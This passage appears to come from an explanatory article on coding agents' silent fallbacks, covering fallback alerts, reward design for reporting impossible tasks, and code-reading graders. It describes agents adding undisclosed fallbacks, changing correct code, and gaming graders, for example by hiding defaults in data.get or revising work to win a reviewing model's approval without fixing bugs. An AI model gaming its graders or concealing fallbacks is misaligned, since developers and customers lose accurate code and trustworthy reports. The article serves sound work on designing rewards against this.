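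Where a fallback is acceptable, an alert can show when it runs too often. During the shop's month of wrong prices, about eight lookups an hour failed. An alert that goes off after more than five fallbacks in an hour would probably have reached an engineer within the first hour or two. Without one, the problem went unnoticed until an accountant found it after 30 days. A percentage alone is a poor trigger because there are few lookups at night, when one failure in three would be 33 percent. If the threshold is too low, people stop reading the alerts because they rarely matter.

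Alerts on fallbacks work only if the code counts each time it uses one. `data.get` returns its default without counting it, so alerts can monitor the fallbacks someone designed but miss those an agent added without telling anyone.

### Changes to training

Developers could give some training tasks tests that require the code to raise the right error. In the earlier reward calculation, including such tests in about 8 percent of tasks was enough. In some tasks, a fallback should be the right response, such as when a font size is missing, or the model may learn to stop at every small problem.

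Training a model with rewards based on running its code takes more computing time and teaches the model only what the tests cover. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) found that these rewards nearly doubled training time for standard language models. It also states that none of the rewards it studied guarantees correct code beyond the tests used. For example, a model trained only on tests that simulate refused connections might still write code that returns a fallback value of 1.0 when a service renames a field.

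Some training tasks should have no working solution, so that the correct answer is to report what is missing. Models seem to need practice at leaving code unchanged. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that in a large share of tasks, coding agents changed code that was already correct, and called this a bias toward action.

A simple calculation shows how the reward affects this choice. Suppose a model believes that a task is impossible with probability *p*, and that it would succeed with probability *s* if the task is possible. If an honest report earns nothing, as under a reward that only runs tests, the model never gains by reporting. If a correct report earns 1, the same as a correct solution, reporting pays when

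*p* > (1 − *p*) × *s*, or *p* > *s* / (1 + *s*).

For *s* = 0.8, the threshold is about 44 percent. If an invented result on an impossible task also loses 1 point, the threshold becomes *s* / (2 + *s*), or about 29 percent. The penalty makes the model report problems it is less sure of. If the penalty is too large, the model will also report problems in tasks it could have finished, so developers need to include matched tasks, such as the same sales page with and without a key.

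A grader can also read the code instead of only running it, and *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* shows why this may be necessary. The study replayed successful runs and marked the first unnecessary defensive action in each. At almost all of these points, the project's files ended up the same whichever action the agent took, and runs with unnecessary actions succeeded as often as the others. A reward for the outcome therefore could not discourage them. Exception handlers do remain in the files, so a grader that reads the code can detect a silent fallback. A grader that only runs the code gives the same reward with or without the fallback if no test triggers a service failure.

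Cursor already gives rewards for coding style, so graders of this kind are practical. But the model may learn to get higher scores without writing better code. Sharma observed this on a small scale, without any training. The reviewing model approved 50 percent of the changes that agents had revised to meet its objections, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Yet the revised changes broke more of the project's written rules and fixed no more bugs.

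A grader that only reads code could also teach a model to avoid the word `except` and put its defaults in `data.get` instead. Developers can make this harder by giving the grader fault-injection test results as well as the code, since the results show whether the customer got a price or an error message.
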